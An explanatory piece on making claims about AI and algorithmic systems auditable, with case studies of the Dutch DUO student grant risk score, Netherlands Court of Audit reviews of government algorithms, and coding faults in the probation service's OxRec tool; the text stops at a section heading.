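# Auditable accountability for AI systems

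## What makes a claim about an AI system checkable

Public bodies, schools and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick benefit claims for investigation, mark work and screen job applicants. Many also publish assurances that the system is fair or safe, or that a person stays in control. Outsiders often have no way to test these assurances. Auditable accountability means arrangements that leave evidence outsiders can examine and give somebody the power to act on it.

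An auditable claim about an AI system specifies in advance its standard, its scope, the records that would settle it, who writes those records and the rule for deciding whether it holds. A statement of intent, such as "we are committed to responsible AI", is a published principle, promise or policy that names no test by which anyone could show it false. An organisation can publish either kind in good faith, and a statement of intent may well describe a well-run system, but outsiders cannot check it.

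### Trustworthiness, accountability and audit

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a glossary from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", and adds that verifiability includes measurement and objective evidence. On this definition, a system that treats everybody well is still not trustworthy if its operator cannot demonstrate that it does. This strict requirement matches the position of somebody who has only the operator's word.

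Accountability concerns people and organisations. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone is not enough, because an agency can publish all its files without any forum reading them. Engineers use the word more narrowly. ISO/IEC treats a system's accountability as the property that lets someone trace an action to one entity. Every action a system takes can be traceable in this way without anyone having to answer for it.

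The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its guidelines for auditing management systems in May 2026. The guidelines define an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria, which are the requirements the auditor compares it against (ISO, 2026).

Some researchers use the word "audit" differently. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, Danaé Metaxa, co-author of a book on auditing AI, describes AI audits as probing a system and measuring its outputs without direct access to its internals. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such outside tests from audits proper, for which it requires formal access. All six researchers work at BABL AI, which sells audits, so they have an interest in how audits are defined. Both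 activities find faults, but a researcher who can only send inputs and read outputs will struggle to establish how the organisation treated other people.

Audit and accountability can also exist without each other. A company may audit itself thoroughly and show no one the result, and a minister may answer to parliament for a failed system that nobody audited.

### Rewriting "our system is fair"

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a model and announces that "our system is fair". An auditor would first have to ask what the lender means. It might mean that the system approves women and men at similar rates, that it wrongly refuses good borrowers equally often in both groups, or only that the model isn't given an applicant's sex. A system can pass the first test and fail the second. The lender also hasn't said which version of the model or which months the claim covers. With so much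 unspecified, the lender can respond to any finding by saying it meant something else.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) lists four things a claim must specify before anyone can audit it: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and the named writers who can supply them to the auditor, and the decision rule. The list was written for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails, but it fits a loan model just as well.

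| Element | "Our system is fair" | A claim the lender could make instead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | None | Lending policy, version 2: the approval rate for women must be at least 90% of the rate for men |
| Actions and period | None | Every personal loan application that customers submitted from 1 January to 30 June 2026 |
| Records and writers | None | The register of applications, which branch staff write; the log of decisions, which the model's operators write |
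| Decision rule | None | The claim holds if the ratio is 0.90 or more and fails if it is lower; it stays open if missing decisions could move the ratio across that line |

A critic may think the 90% threshold is far too low, or that approval rates are the wrong measure altogether, and the lender now has to defend a choice that was hidden behind the word "fair". Whether a claim is auditable depends on its form, so an auditable claim can still be false, trivial or unambitious.

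Zhao and colleagues define three verdicts for claims of the type "every action met the policy". Such a claim is *contradicted* when the records establish one authentic violation, even if other records are missing. It is *supported* only when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each one conformed. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record. When the violation is an absence, such as an approval that nobody gave, the record that should hold the approval must be complete, since a gap may only mean that an entry was lost.

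The third verdict is needed when the records would be exactly the same whether the claim was true or false. A rule that uses only those records must return the same verdict in both cases, so either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them.

The lender's claim is about a rate, so no single application can disprove it, but the same difficulty arises. Suppose the decision log lists 1,000 women, of whom the model approved 620, and 1,000 men, of whom it approved 650. The ratio is 0.62 / 0.65, or about 0.95, so an auditor with only the log would pass the claim. But the branch register shows that 1,200 women applied. If the lender refused all 200 of the women missing from the log, the approval rate for women drops to 620 / 1,200, about 52%, and the ratio to 0.79. If it approved them all, the ratio rises to 1.05. The auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true until someone finds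 those 200 decisions.

With a verdict of this kind, an organisation cannot count missing evidence as a clean result, and it learns what to record next time. Zhao and colleagues want auditors to report a lost log as a failing, separately from the verdict on the claim. They have not yet tested the method, and their worked example, about an agent that emails documents, uses invented records. The verdict covers only the stated policy, not legal compliance or responsibility.

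### What accountants already knew

Accounting has similar requirements for assurance engagements, in which a practitioner examines a subject against set criteria and writes a conclusion that others will rely on. ISAE 3000, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers. The practitioner must also expect to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion. Unless the law compels the work, the practitioner must decline it if these preconditions are missing and the client cannot supply them, or if the client restricts the work so tightly that the practitioner expects to reach no conclusion. Under these rules, a practitioner would turn down a lender that wanted a certificate of fairness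 but withheld its decision log.

Guidance on suitable criteria from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, excludes "vague descriptions of expectations". Its example is customer satisfaction. One evaluator counts the complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, another counts repeat purchases within three months, and the two may reach different results about the same firm. ICAEW also offers a test for laws and regulations. If two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under a rule, the rule is probably too vague to serve as a criterion, and management has to write down how it applied the rule and why. "Fair" fails that test, and so would many legal duties that use the word.

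Zhao and colleagues adopted this structure. Their policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. They left out materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), sampling, and auditor independence, so "supported" in their sense means less than a professional opinion.

They also borrowed a distinction that outsiders to accounting tend to miss. ACCA's *The audit of assertions*, a guide for accountancy students, separates occurrence, meaning that recorded events really happened, from completeness, meaning that every event that should have been recorded was. An auditor tests occurrence by tracing ledger entries back to their orders and dispatch notes, and tests completeness by tracing orders forward to the ledger. At the lender, someone who traced a sample of decision log entries back to applications would find everything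 in order, however large the sample. To find the 200 missing women, they would have to start from the register and look for the matching entries in the log.

Integrity means that nobody altered the records after they were made. A log can have integrity and still omit half of what happened.

### Who audits, and what they examine

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation. In a first-party audit, the organisation checks itself or has someone do it on its behalf. A second-party audit is done by a party with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer inspecting a supplier. Independent bodies, such as certification firms and regulators, carry out third-party audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, defines second and third parties differently. Its second party is a contractor that the developer hires, such as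 a big accountancy firm, and its third party has no contract with the developer. A firm that a developer pays for a certificate is therefore a third party in ISO's scheme and a second party in the paper's. It is simplest to count both customers and hired contractors as second parties, and to keep "third party" for an outsider independent of both.

An auditor's financial ties to the audited organisation matter more than whether it is called a third party. Lam and colleagues accept that the audited organisation may pay the auditor, as is normal in financial auditing, provided that rigorous safeguards limit the conflict of interest. They list options such as barring auditors from selling other services to the same client, making them legally liable for false assurance, and having government select them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that conflicts of interest can undermine even nominally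 third-party audits, citing audits of companies' environmental and social records.

First-party auditors can see nearly everything, but organisations rarely share the results with outsiders (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*), and the public gives such audits little credit. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, says their value depends on how much power and independence the internal unit has, and would call a check by the product team itself an evaluation rather than an audit.

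Auditors also differ in what they examine. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, distinguish governance audits, which look at an organisation's procedures, from model audits and application audits, which look at performance. In a governance audit of the lender, auditors would check whether a committee approved the model and whether anyone follows up complaints. In a model audit, they would run the scoring model on test cases. In an application audit, they would examine the decisions customers received, including those where staff overruled the score. A good result in one audit is weak evidence about the other two, because a committee may have met every month and still approved a bad model. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues argue that the three give effective assurance only when they are coordinated.

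Each task needs its own kind of access. Diakopoulos treats black-box access, the ability to send inputs and observe outputs, as the minimum. White-box access adds the model's parameters and source code, and some questions need material from outside the model, such as its training data. Even with full access, an auditor has to choose between running tests and reviewing tests that the organisation ran. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on review because they think people who run a test are badly placed to judge its rigour. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. This seems important where the organisation wrote all the evidence, because anything it left out will also be missing from the review.

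### The documents an auditor meets

Three kinds of document come up again and again:

- A model card is a short description, usually by the developer, of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where its limits lie.
- An impact assessment is a document, written before or during use, that sets out a system's purpose, risks and safeguards.
- A log is a time-ordered record of what a system did; if a reviewer can also reconstruct from it who authorised each step, it amounts to an audit trail.

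Governments now require some forms of AI documentation by law, but these forms provide different information. A model card or an impact assessment can show what the developer expected, but only a record of operation shows what happened to a given applicant in a given month. Lam and colleagues also distinguish impact assessments from audits by their results. An assessment ends in an open list of risks, whereas an audit has to reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that readers can act on.

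Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documentation as slow and optional, and that many organisations lack effective logging. In the same chapter, they distinguish auditability from transparency, which means that information about a system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how the system reaches its results. A system is auditable if an independent party can evaluate it against a set standard, which is possible even when nobody can explain the model's inner workings. For example, an auditor can check the lender's approval ratio without knowing why the model scored anyone as it did.

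### From a finding to a consequence

Even a sound audit changes nothing by itself. Diakopoulos argues that audits do not guarantee accountability. They produce information, which a forum must then work to understand, use and apply. Bovens noticed the same limit in public administration much earlier. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and recommend improvements, but they usually cannot enforce their recommendations, so parliament must press the minister, who presses the agency.

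According to Lam and colleagues, neither the results nor the procedures of most algorithm audits are published, often because the client's contract requires confidentiality, so the information never reaches a forum. Publication can have consequences even where nobody can impose a fine, since Bovens counts a damaged reputation among the consequences an actor may face. Its effect depends partly on the quality of the audit. Diakopoulos notes that an organisation that can attack the method can dispute what the findings mean. A decision rule that both sides accepted beforehand makes such disputes harder.

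The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This could happen, for example, if AI systems were certified against a weak standard.

Five questions therefore bear on any organisation's claim about its AI:

1. What does the organisation claim, and by what standard? A lax standard can turn a poor system into a passing one.
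2. Who holds the records, and who wrote them? If the organisation wrote them all, a checker needs some second source before accepting that they are complete.
3. Who does the checking, and who pays for it?
4. What may the checker see: outputs only, the model itself, or the decisions that real people received?
5. What follows a bad finding? Somebody may have the power to stop the system, fine its owner or reopen old decisions, or the matter may end with a report on a website.

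## The Dutch student grant risk score

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO scored students to decide whose address to check. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. In 2024, a vocational student living away received about 297 euros a month, compared with 91 euros for one living at home, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*. Some students claimed the higher amount while still living with their parents, and DUO intended the score to identify them.

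When questions about discrimination came up in 2017, 2020 and 2021, DUO or the education ministry, which oversees it, answered that the criteria were objective or that race played no part. These answers were correct about the inputs, but nobody had measured how often students of different backgrounds were checked. Auditors did so in 2024 and found that students with a non-European background had been six times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be picked for a check.

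### From a score to a home visit

The score involved no machine learning. Officials wrote the rules by hand, and Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + age adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A table set the points by the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. A student aged 15 to 18 with the same postcode as the parents got 120 points, and one aged 25 to 50 who lived more than 50 kilometres away got 5. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for certain mismatches between the ages in DUO's records and in the municipal register.

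Scores ran from 0 to 180. DUO treated 60 to 79 as high risk and 80 or above as very high. If DUO did not know where a student's parents lived, the student scored 0 and went into a separate "unknown" category.

| Age and distance from parents | Points | Score in vocational levels 1–2 | Score at university |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, under 1 km | 100 | 120 (very high) | 80 (very high) |
| 20, 5 to 10 km | 65 | 78 (high) | 52 (medium) |
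| 22, 20 to 50 km | 20 | 24 (low) | 16 (very low) |
| Any age, distance unknown | 0 | 0 (unknown) | 0 (unknown) |

Two 20-year-olds who lived equally far from their parents could thus land in different categories because of their type of education alone.

The weights were based on little evidence. Amnesty International traces them to a workshop in March 2010, where the ministry, DUO and several municipalities exchanged ideas about risk criteria, and to a pilot with 80 addresses. Investigators later found no document that justified the weights. DUO had estimated that younger students and those in "lower" education moved out less often. Amnesty objects that students in a group that mostly lives at home aren't therefore more likely to lie about where they live.

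A DUO employee chose students for visits by hand, going down a list for each region in order of score. Staff looked for students who lived close to their parents, with relatives, or in a small dwelling with many residents. They skipped student houses, care institutions and people living alone. Distance to the parents therefore counted twice, once in the score and again in the selection.

Inspectors, mostly from private companies, then visited unannounced and could question the neighbours if nobody opened the door. They made about 24,000 visits between 2012 and 2022. DUO decided each case based on the inspectors' report. After a 2011 change in the law, it only had to show that the student plausibly did not live at the address. It could then reclaim the extra grant and add a fine of up to half that amount, or the full amount for a repeat offence.

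One former student told Amnesty International that he had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. Inspectors visited four times during the day and found nobody home, and three neighbours said they had never seen "a student" there. A court let DUO take back 1,269.60 euros on this evidence, but in a separate case it struck down the fine of 634.80 euros because a punishment required stronger proof.

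### Warnings and a survey of lawyers

PwC, the accountancy firm the ministry later hired to investigate, found four clear signals of possible bias between 2010 and June 2023 that had not received enough care. Some concerned vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. In 2020 DUO accidentally sent a group of students an email that showed all their addresses, and one recipient noticed that nearly every surname was non-Dutch. That student's lawyer raised possible bias with DUO and then in court. DUO rejected the suggestion, and the court did not look into the risk profile.

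DUO also hired Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Its first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing Prejudice"), found no sign that parliament, the press or lawyers had ever warned DUO about bias, although the criteria had been public since 2012. This finding is hard to reconcile with PwC's count or the lawyer's account. The foundation worked from material DUO supplied and acknowledged that it could not tell whether it had received every document, so its file may have been incomplete.

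Students were poorly placed to object. Most of the ten lawyers whom Amnesty International interviewed had not known during their cases that a risk profile existed. From 2022, DUO described the profile in a standard text, which listed age and distance but left out type of education.

In June 2023 a group of Dutch news organisations published a survey of 32 lawyers. The lawyers had represented 376 students against DUO, of whom 367 (97.6%) had a migration background. This was weak evidence because the lawyers had judged their clients' origins themselves, and students who hire a lawyer may not be representative of all the students DUO checked. The minister still responded by immediately suspending the profile, switching to random checks and commissioning outside research.

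### Why the auditors had no data on ethnicity

Under European law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. It often works through a proxy, a permitted trait that correlates with a protected one. Holstege and colleagues cite a Spanish pension rule that treated part-time workers differently. More than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women, and the EU's Court of Justice found the rule indirectly discriminatory.

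An auditor looking for a proxy has to know who belongs to the protected group, and DUO had no record of students' ethnicity. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the collection of such data to protect people from its misuse. The restriction also makes it difficult to find out whether a neutral-looking rule harms them. The EU's AI Act allows an exception where bias detection strictly requires it, but lawyers still disagree about how the two laws interact.

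To work around the gap, PwC compared neighbourhoods and found that DUO was more likely to select students from areas with many residents of migrant origin. This made bias very likely but did not prove it. Algorithm Audit could at first compare students only by education, age and distance. It still found that in 2014 students who shared their parents' postcode had 8.3 times the average chance of a visit, while their scores were only 3.7 times the average, so something in the manual selection was raising their chance further.

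Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has records of where residents and their parents were born. In May 2024 it gave DUO and the auditors aggregate figures on more than 300,000 grant recipients. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld counts for the smallest groups. The auditors could see how many students in a risk category had a migration background, but not which students did.

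### The disparity at each step

The second report, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), follows students through the process. A student has a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The table shows this group's share of students at each step and its chance of reaching that step relative to students of Dutch origin.

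| Step | Share, 2014 | Relative chance, 2014 | Share, 2019 | Relative chance, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients of the grant | 22.0% | – | about 39% | – |
| High or very high score | 36.0% | 2.0 | 37.7% | 0.9 |
| Selected for a check | 63.2% | 6.2 | 69.1% | 3.6 |

In 2014, DUO selected 2,810 of roughly 248,650 students, including about 3.2% of recipients with a non-European background and 0.5% of those of Dutch origin. Recipients with a non-European background were also three times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse.

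Type of education and distance from parents were proxies for a non-European background. In 2014, 63.3% of grant recipients in the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was above 40% among recipients who lived within a kilometre of their parents (but not at the same postcode), and 11.1% among those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset these two effects, because recipients with a non-European background tended to be older and older students received lower risk scores.

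The manual step added more disparity than the formula. Among students with high scores in 2014, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Among students with low scores, they were 1.8 times as likely. Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggested that the work instructions, such as the rule to skip student houses, might be a cause, but did not investigate further.

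By 2019, most recipients were vocational students, and many of those born outside Europe had parents whose address DUO did not know. These students scored 0, which lowered the whole group's relative chance of a high score to 0.9. An auditor who tested only the formula, using that measure and the 2019 data, could have passed it. Yet DUO selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often.

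In the four years the auditors examined, between 79% and 85% of the students who objected to a finding of misuse had a non-European background. These figures broadly confirm the journalists' survey. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* quotes the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, telling parliament that the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought".

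These data don't show whether students with a migration background misuse the grant more often. DUO found more misuse among them partly because it checked them more often. Random samples would avoid that problem, but DUO had drawn only two usable ones, and these included too few students to compare by origin (387 in 2014 and 293 in 2017).

### Searching for bias without data on origin

Because most organisations cannot count on figures from a statistics office, Holstege and colleagues used DUO's data to test whether a clustering tool could have exposed the problem without such figures. All seven researchers had worked for the foundation that publishes the tool, so they were testing their own product.

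The researchers began with a bias metric, a number for each student that the tool averages and compares across groups. They set it to 1 if the student's score was high or very high and 0 otherwise, so a group's average is the share of its members that DUO flagged. The tool tests for demographic parity, which means equal shares in every group. This test does not measure whether the flags were right. To check that, they would have needed the true outcomes, which they had only for the 3,179 students whom DUO had reviewed by hand.

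The tool starts with all students in one group. In each round it takes the group in which the metric varies most, skipping any it has already tried. For a yes-or-no metric, that is the group whose flagged share is closest to half. It then splits this group in two with k-modes, a method that groups students who match on most traits, in this case education, age band and distance band. The tool keeps a split only if both new groups are large enough, and it stops when it can make no more such splits. For 2014 the researchers ran it on 214,599 students, leaving out the 34,050 with an unknown score.

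A method that searches for differences between groups will find some even in pure noise. The researchers therefore used the tool to find groups in 80% of the data and tested the differences on the remaining 20%. In simulations without any bias, differences between groups appeared in the data used for clustering but disappeared in the held-out data.

Testing several groups also increases the risk of a false alarm. With three tests, each allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one can reach 15%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the three uses a threshold of about 1.7%. This stricter threshold causes the tests to miss more real differences.

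The tool returned three groups for 2014:

| Group | Share of students | Flagged as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 26.3% | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 57.4% | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 16.3% | 50% | 41% |

In the held-out data, DUO had flagged 49.5% of the third group and 14.0% of everyone else, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The last column is an estimate because the researchers had no individual data on origin and instead weighted the national figures for each of the 160 combinations of education, age and distance. For 2019, the tool found two groups, of which DUO had flagged 46% and 17%. Again, the group flagged more often had the larger estimated share of students with a non-European background.

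The statistical result is unremarkable because the tool sorted students by the same three traits that DUO's formula used and was therefore almost certain to find groups with very different scores. The tool's useful output was its description of the third group, which might have alerted an official who knew that vocational students living near their parents often have a migration background. Anyone else would have had to learn of the link to origin from Statistics Netherlands. The exercise also covered only the score, not the manual selection, where most of the 2014 disparity arose.

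Holstege and colleagues say that the tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination, and they offer it as a starting point for human experts. Unequal rates, including the much stronger figures from Statistics Netherlands, do not settle the legal question of whether the rule had a legitimate aim and whether the means were appropriate and necessary. Amnesty International addressed that question and argued that DUO could not justify its criteria because it had never properly validated them or examined their side effects.

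### Apology, court ruling and compensation

On 1 March 2024, two months before the figures on origin arrived, Dijkgraaf and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination. The ministry then wrote to about 5,000 students DUO had visited between 2019 and 2023. Privacy rules had required DUO to delete the personal data of students it visited earlier.

According to the timeline *DUO CUB*, a district court ruled on 29 October 2024 that evidence from an indirectly discriminatory check is invalid. The court annulled DUO's decision to withdraw a student's grant because DUO had used a discriminatory profile to select the student for a check. Judges in earlier cases had apparently never examined the profile.

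Two weeks later the government announced that it would reverse all decisions from 2012 to June 2023 that were based on the profile, and repay the students. Holstege and colleagues put the cost of the compensation plan at 61 million euros. The Dutch data protection authority published its own report the same day and concluded that the algorithm was discriminatory.

### Targeted or random checks

The ministry still wants to concentrate checks on likely misuse, mainly because it argues that targeted checks find misuse more often. Algorithm Audit reports that random checks found misuse in 3.6% of cases in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017, while DUO's targeted process found it in 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. At those rates, DUO would have to check about 2,700 randomly chosen students to find 100 cases, against about 270 with targeting. Random selection would therefore subject many more honest students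 to a home visit for each case found, and the visits are intrusive, since inspectors may ask to look into cupboards. The ministry adds that random checks since the summer of 2023 have found misuse in only 0.54% of cases.

The higher rates come from the whole process, including the manual selection, so they do not measure the score alone. Amnesty International argues that they probably include students whom DUO wrongly accused, because DUO had to prove so little. That is plausible, but the same low standard applied to the random checks of 2014 and 2017, so the standard does not explain a tenfold gap. The 0.54% is a poor comparison because DUO now lets students submit further evidence after a visit. Even with targeting, more than 60% of the checks found no misuse.

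In the random samples, Algorithm Audit also found no consistent link between misuse and type of education or age, so DUO had little basis for using the education factor, which was a strong proxy for origin. Some distance bands did predict misuse, but distance was also a strong proxy for origin. Whether to use distance therefore depends on how much unequal treatment a better hit rate justifies, which no statistical test can decide.

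In 2026, the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism advised public bodies to stop data-driven profiling altogether. They should instead check everyone or draw random samples without any prior filter, according to Cursor's *State Commission*, a report from a Dutch university news site. The government had set up the commission after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk model used non-Dutch nationality as a criterion. The commission argues that these methods carry less risk of discrimination, are easier to explain and help to maintain public trust. They also make expensive repairs less likely, and the 61 million euros gives that point some support. These reasons hold even if random checks find less misuse than profiling does.

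The commission criticised DUO for not looking hard enough at alternatives to the algorithm. It also said that if the government profiles people anyway, the government should first demonstrate that profiling is necessary and proportionate, and somebody should assess whether it has discriminatory effects. Other Dutch authorities have also used risk scores, including the probation service and, in a trial, the city of Amsterdam.

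DUO is now building a new system to detect misuse of the grant. According to Cursor, the current education minister, Rianne Letschert, says it will be independently reviewed in advance. If staff again choose from a list by hand, the reviewers will need to examine their instructions as well as any formula, with figures on students' origin for both steps.

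## Government auditors examine public algorithms in the Netherlands and New York

The Dutch education ministry commissioned its investigations of DUO only after journalists published their survey. Audit offices and inspectorates, however, can choose to examine a system before there is a scandal. Two Dutch bodies have done this with government algorithms: the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how ministries spend money and run their operations, and the Inspectorate of Justice and Security. In New York, the state comptroller has twice examined how the city's agencies govern their use of AI.

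### The Court of Audit's framework

When the court prepared to audit individual algorithms, the government had no list of basic requirements that every algorithm had to meet. The court consulted many government organisations and drew one up in 2021. Because agencies had helped write the requirements, they could not easily dismiss them later.

The framework has four themes. The court, publishing as Algemene Rekenkamer, its Dutch name, listed the main points under each in its annual report on the justice ministry, *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026).

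| Theme | What the auditors look for |
|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | A stated purpose, targets for quality and performance, a weighing of risks, monitoring, and management of the software from introduction to replacement |
| Model and data | A model that works in line with its purpose and that staff can explain, performance criteria, good data, updates when the rules change |
| Privacy | Clear responsibilities, a data protection impact assessment, a test for discrimination, information for the people affected |
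| General IT controls | Control over who has access, logging, control over changes to the software, backups |

The auditors treat each point as a risk. They check whether the organisation limits it and then rate the remaining risk as high, medium or low. A low rating means that the organisation has taken suitable precautions, not that the auditors measured how often the algorithm was right.

### The 2022 audit of nine algorithms

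For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose systems in current use. It looked for a large effect on citizens or businesses, a high risk of irresponsible use, and a mix of types and policy areas. One of the simpler algorithms found the right address for a traffic fine. Others helped decide who received housing benefit, which businesses got support during the COVID-19 pandemic and whether an applicant was medically fit to drive.

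Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. Of the other six, three failed several requirements. The police used one of these three, the Criminality Anticipation System, to forecast where and when incidents were likely, and did not check it for bias. The court found that the police could not rule out bias in the forecasts, but it did not establish that the forecasts were biased.

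The other two belonged to the justice ministry's migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data. Both had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office used its algorithm to assess the quality of passport photographs but could not independently verify that the assessments were correct, so it had to rely on its supplier. The court warned that this could lead to discrimination.

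The most widespread failure was that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Access control is one of the basic requirements, so these were presumably the same six that failed. They included the tax administration's benefits department and the Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions. If weak access control lets anyone alter the data unnoticed, a later auditor cannot rely on the records.

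The court recommended written agreements with suppliers, better IT controls and regular checks for bias during both design and use. The state secretary for digitisation promised to tackle the shortcomings with the organisations concerned. The court also pointed out that switching an algorithm off has drawbacks. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, and the court noted that civil servants then have more manual work and get fewer warnings of possible misuse.

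### The 2024 survey and the public register

The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2022 audit covered nine systems that the court already knew about. In 2024 the court asked 70 government organisations what AI they had. They reported 433 current or past systems, of which 167 were still experiments and 141 had ended. Most of the organisations (88%) used no more than three systems.

Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, appeared in the Algorithm Register, a public website on which Dutch government bodies describe their algorithms. Some of the omissions matter little to citizens, since about two thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text. But people could not rely on the register to learn what AI the government used.

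The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system met expectations, sometimes because they had set no goals beforehand. They were more positive about the 141 systems they had abandoned, reporting that 82 had performed as expected or better and that they had ended these for other reasons, such as a lack of capacity to develop them further.

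The organisations reported all of these figures themselves. They also rated the risk of their own systems and called most of them "minimal risk". The court saw an incentive to choose a low rating, because the EU's AI Act places extra conditions on high-risk systems. The survey therefore gives a better idea of how much was missing from the register than of how risky the missing systems were.

### Police profiles for passing cars

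In May 2026 the court reported on iTrechter, software the Dutch police use to analyse data from sensors such as cameras that read number plates. The police build profiles of criminal behaviour, and when a passing car matches one, iTrechter produces a "hit". The court examined how a team that patrols motorways and other main routes uses the software. Officers on this team decide from experience which hits to follow up, and they must observe other suspicious behaviour in addition to a hit before they can use police powers.

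The auditors checked 48 risks and concluded that the police controlled most of them well or partly. Before the police may use a profile, several departments consider whether it is lawful and suitable, and a public prosecutor must approve it. No profile may run for more than a year. The team and the people who build the profiles discuss them often and correct mistakes quickly.

However, the police did not keep track of how many of the motorway team's hits officers had followed up, or how many of those had produced a result. The police told the court that applications like iTrechter were very valuable at a time of growing threats and budget cuts. That may be true, but they had no records to support it. The missing records also make it hard to find out how often a profile leads officers to stop innocent drivers.

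The police had also never carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires for processing on this scale. The Algemene Rekenkamer accepted that the prosecutor's approval reduced the risk of direct discrimination and unlawful use of data. But for some profiles the police had not properly explained why they needed the data, and the standard form had no question about indirect discrimination, the kind the DUO auditors found. The software was so old that it could fail beyond repair, and the police had been trying to replace it for five years.

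### How the probation service's risk score works

The court's auditors mostly examined precautions. Inspectors at the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) went further in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms") by reading the source code of a risk score and recalculating its results.

The Dutch probation service consists of three organisations that advise prosecutors and courts on suspects and convicted people. Since 2018, its staff have used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years. They must complete it in every advisory case, and used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. They enter 13 characteristics of the person, including age, sex, length of detention, work, income, a neighbourhood score, and alcohol and drug misuse.

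Each answer raises or lowers a score by a fixed amount, called a parameter. In the calculation for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. A formula turns the total into a percentage, which determines the risk category:

| Category | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 30% | under 10% |
| Medium | 30–50% | 10–30% |
| High | over 50% | over 30% |

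The software automatically enters the percentage and the category in the probation report, which goes to the court. The inspectors found references to OxRec in 97 published judgments.

OxRec's developers at Oxford University were unusually open. They had published the formulas and parameters, and at the probation service's request they had tested the tool on Dutch data before the service adopted it. The inspectors concluded that the service was transparent about its use of algorithms. A reviewer who read only the publications would have found a documented model with some known weaknesses, but would not have learned that the service's software calculated something different from that model.

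### Swapped formulas and a wrong number

The inspectors compared the code with the published model and found three faults. The version history and design documents showed that all three had been there since 2018.

OxRec uses one formula for people who have been in detention and another for those who have not. In the most serious error, the software applied each formula to the wrong group, so it set the risk too low for detainees and too high for everyone else.

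The second fault partly hid the first. The software counted people who had spent less than six months in detention as non-detainees. Because the formulas were swapped, it applied the detainee formula to them, which was correct by accident. Fixing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

The third fault was in the parameter for drug misuse. For general reoffending, the software used 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. OxRec is a Cox model, a standard statistical method for estimating how soon an event happens, in which a parameter *b* multiplies the rate of the event by e^*b*. Drug misuse should therefore have multiplied the rate of reoffending by about 1.77, but the software multiplied it by 1.67. This lowered the estimated risk of every drug user, though the swap could change a score by much more.

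### Missing data and Swedish prisoners

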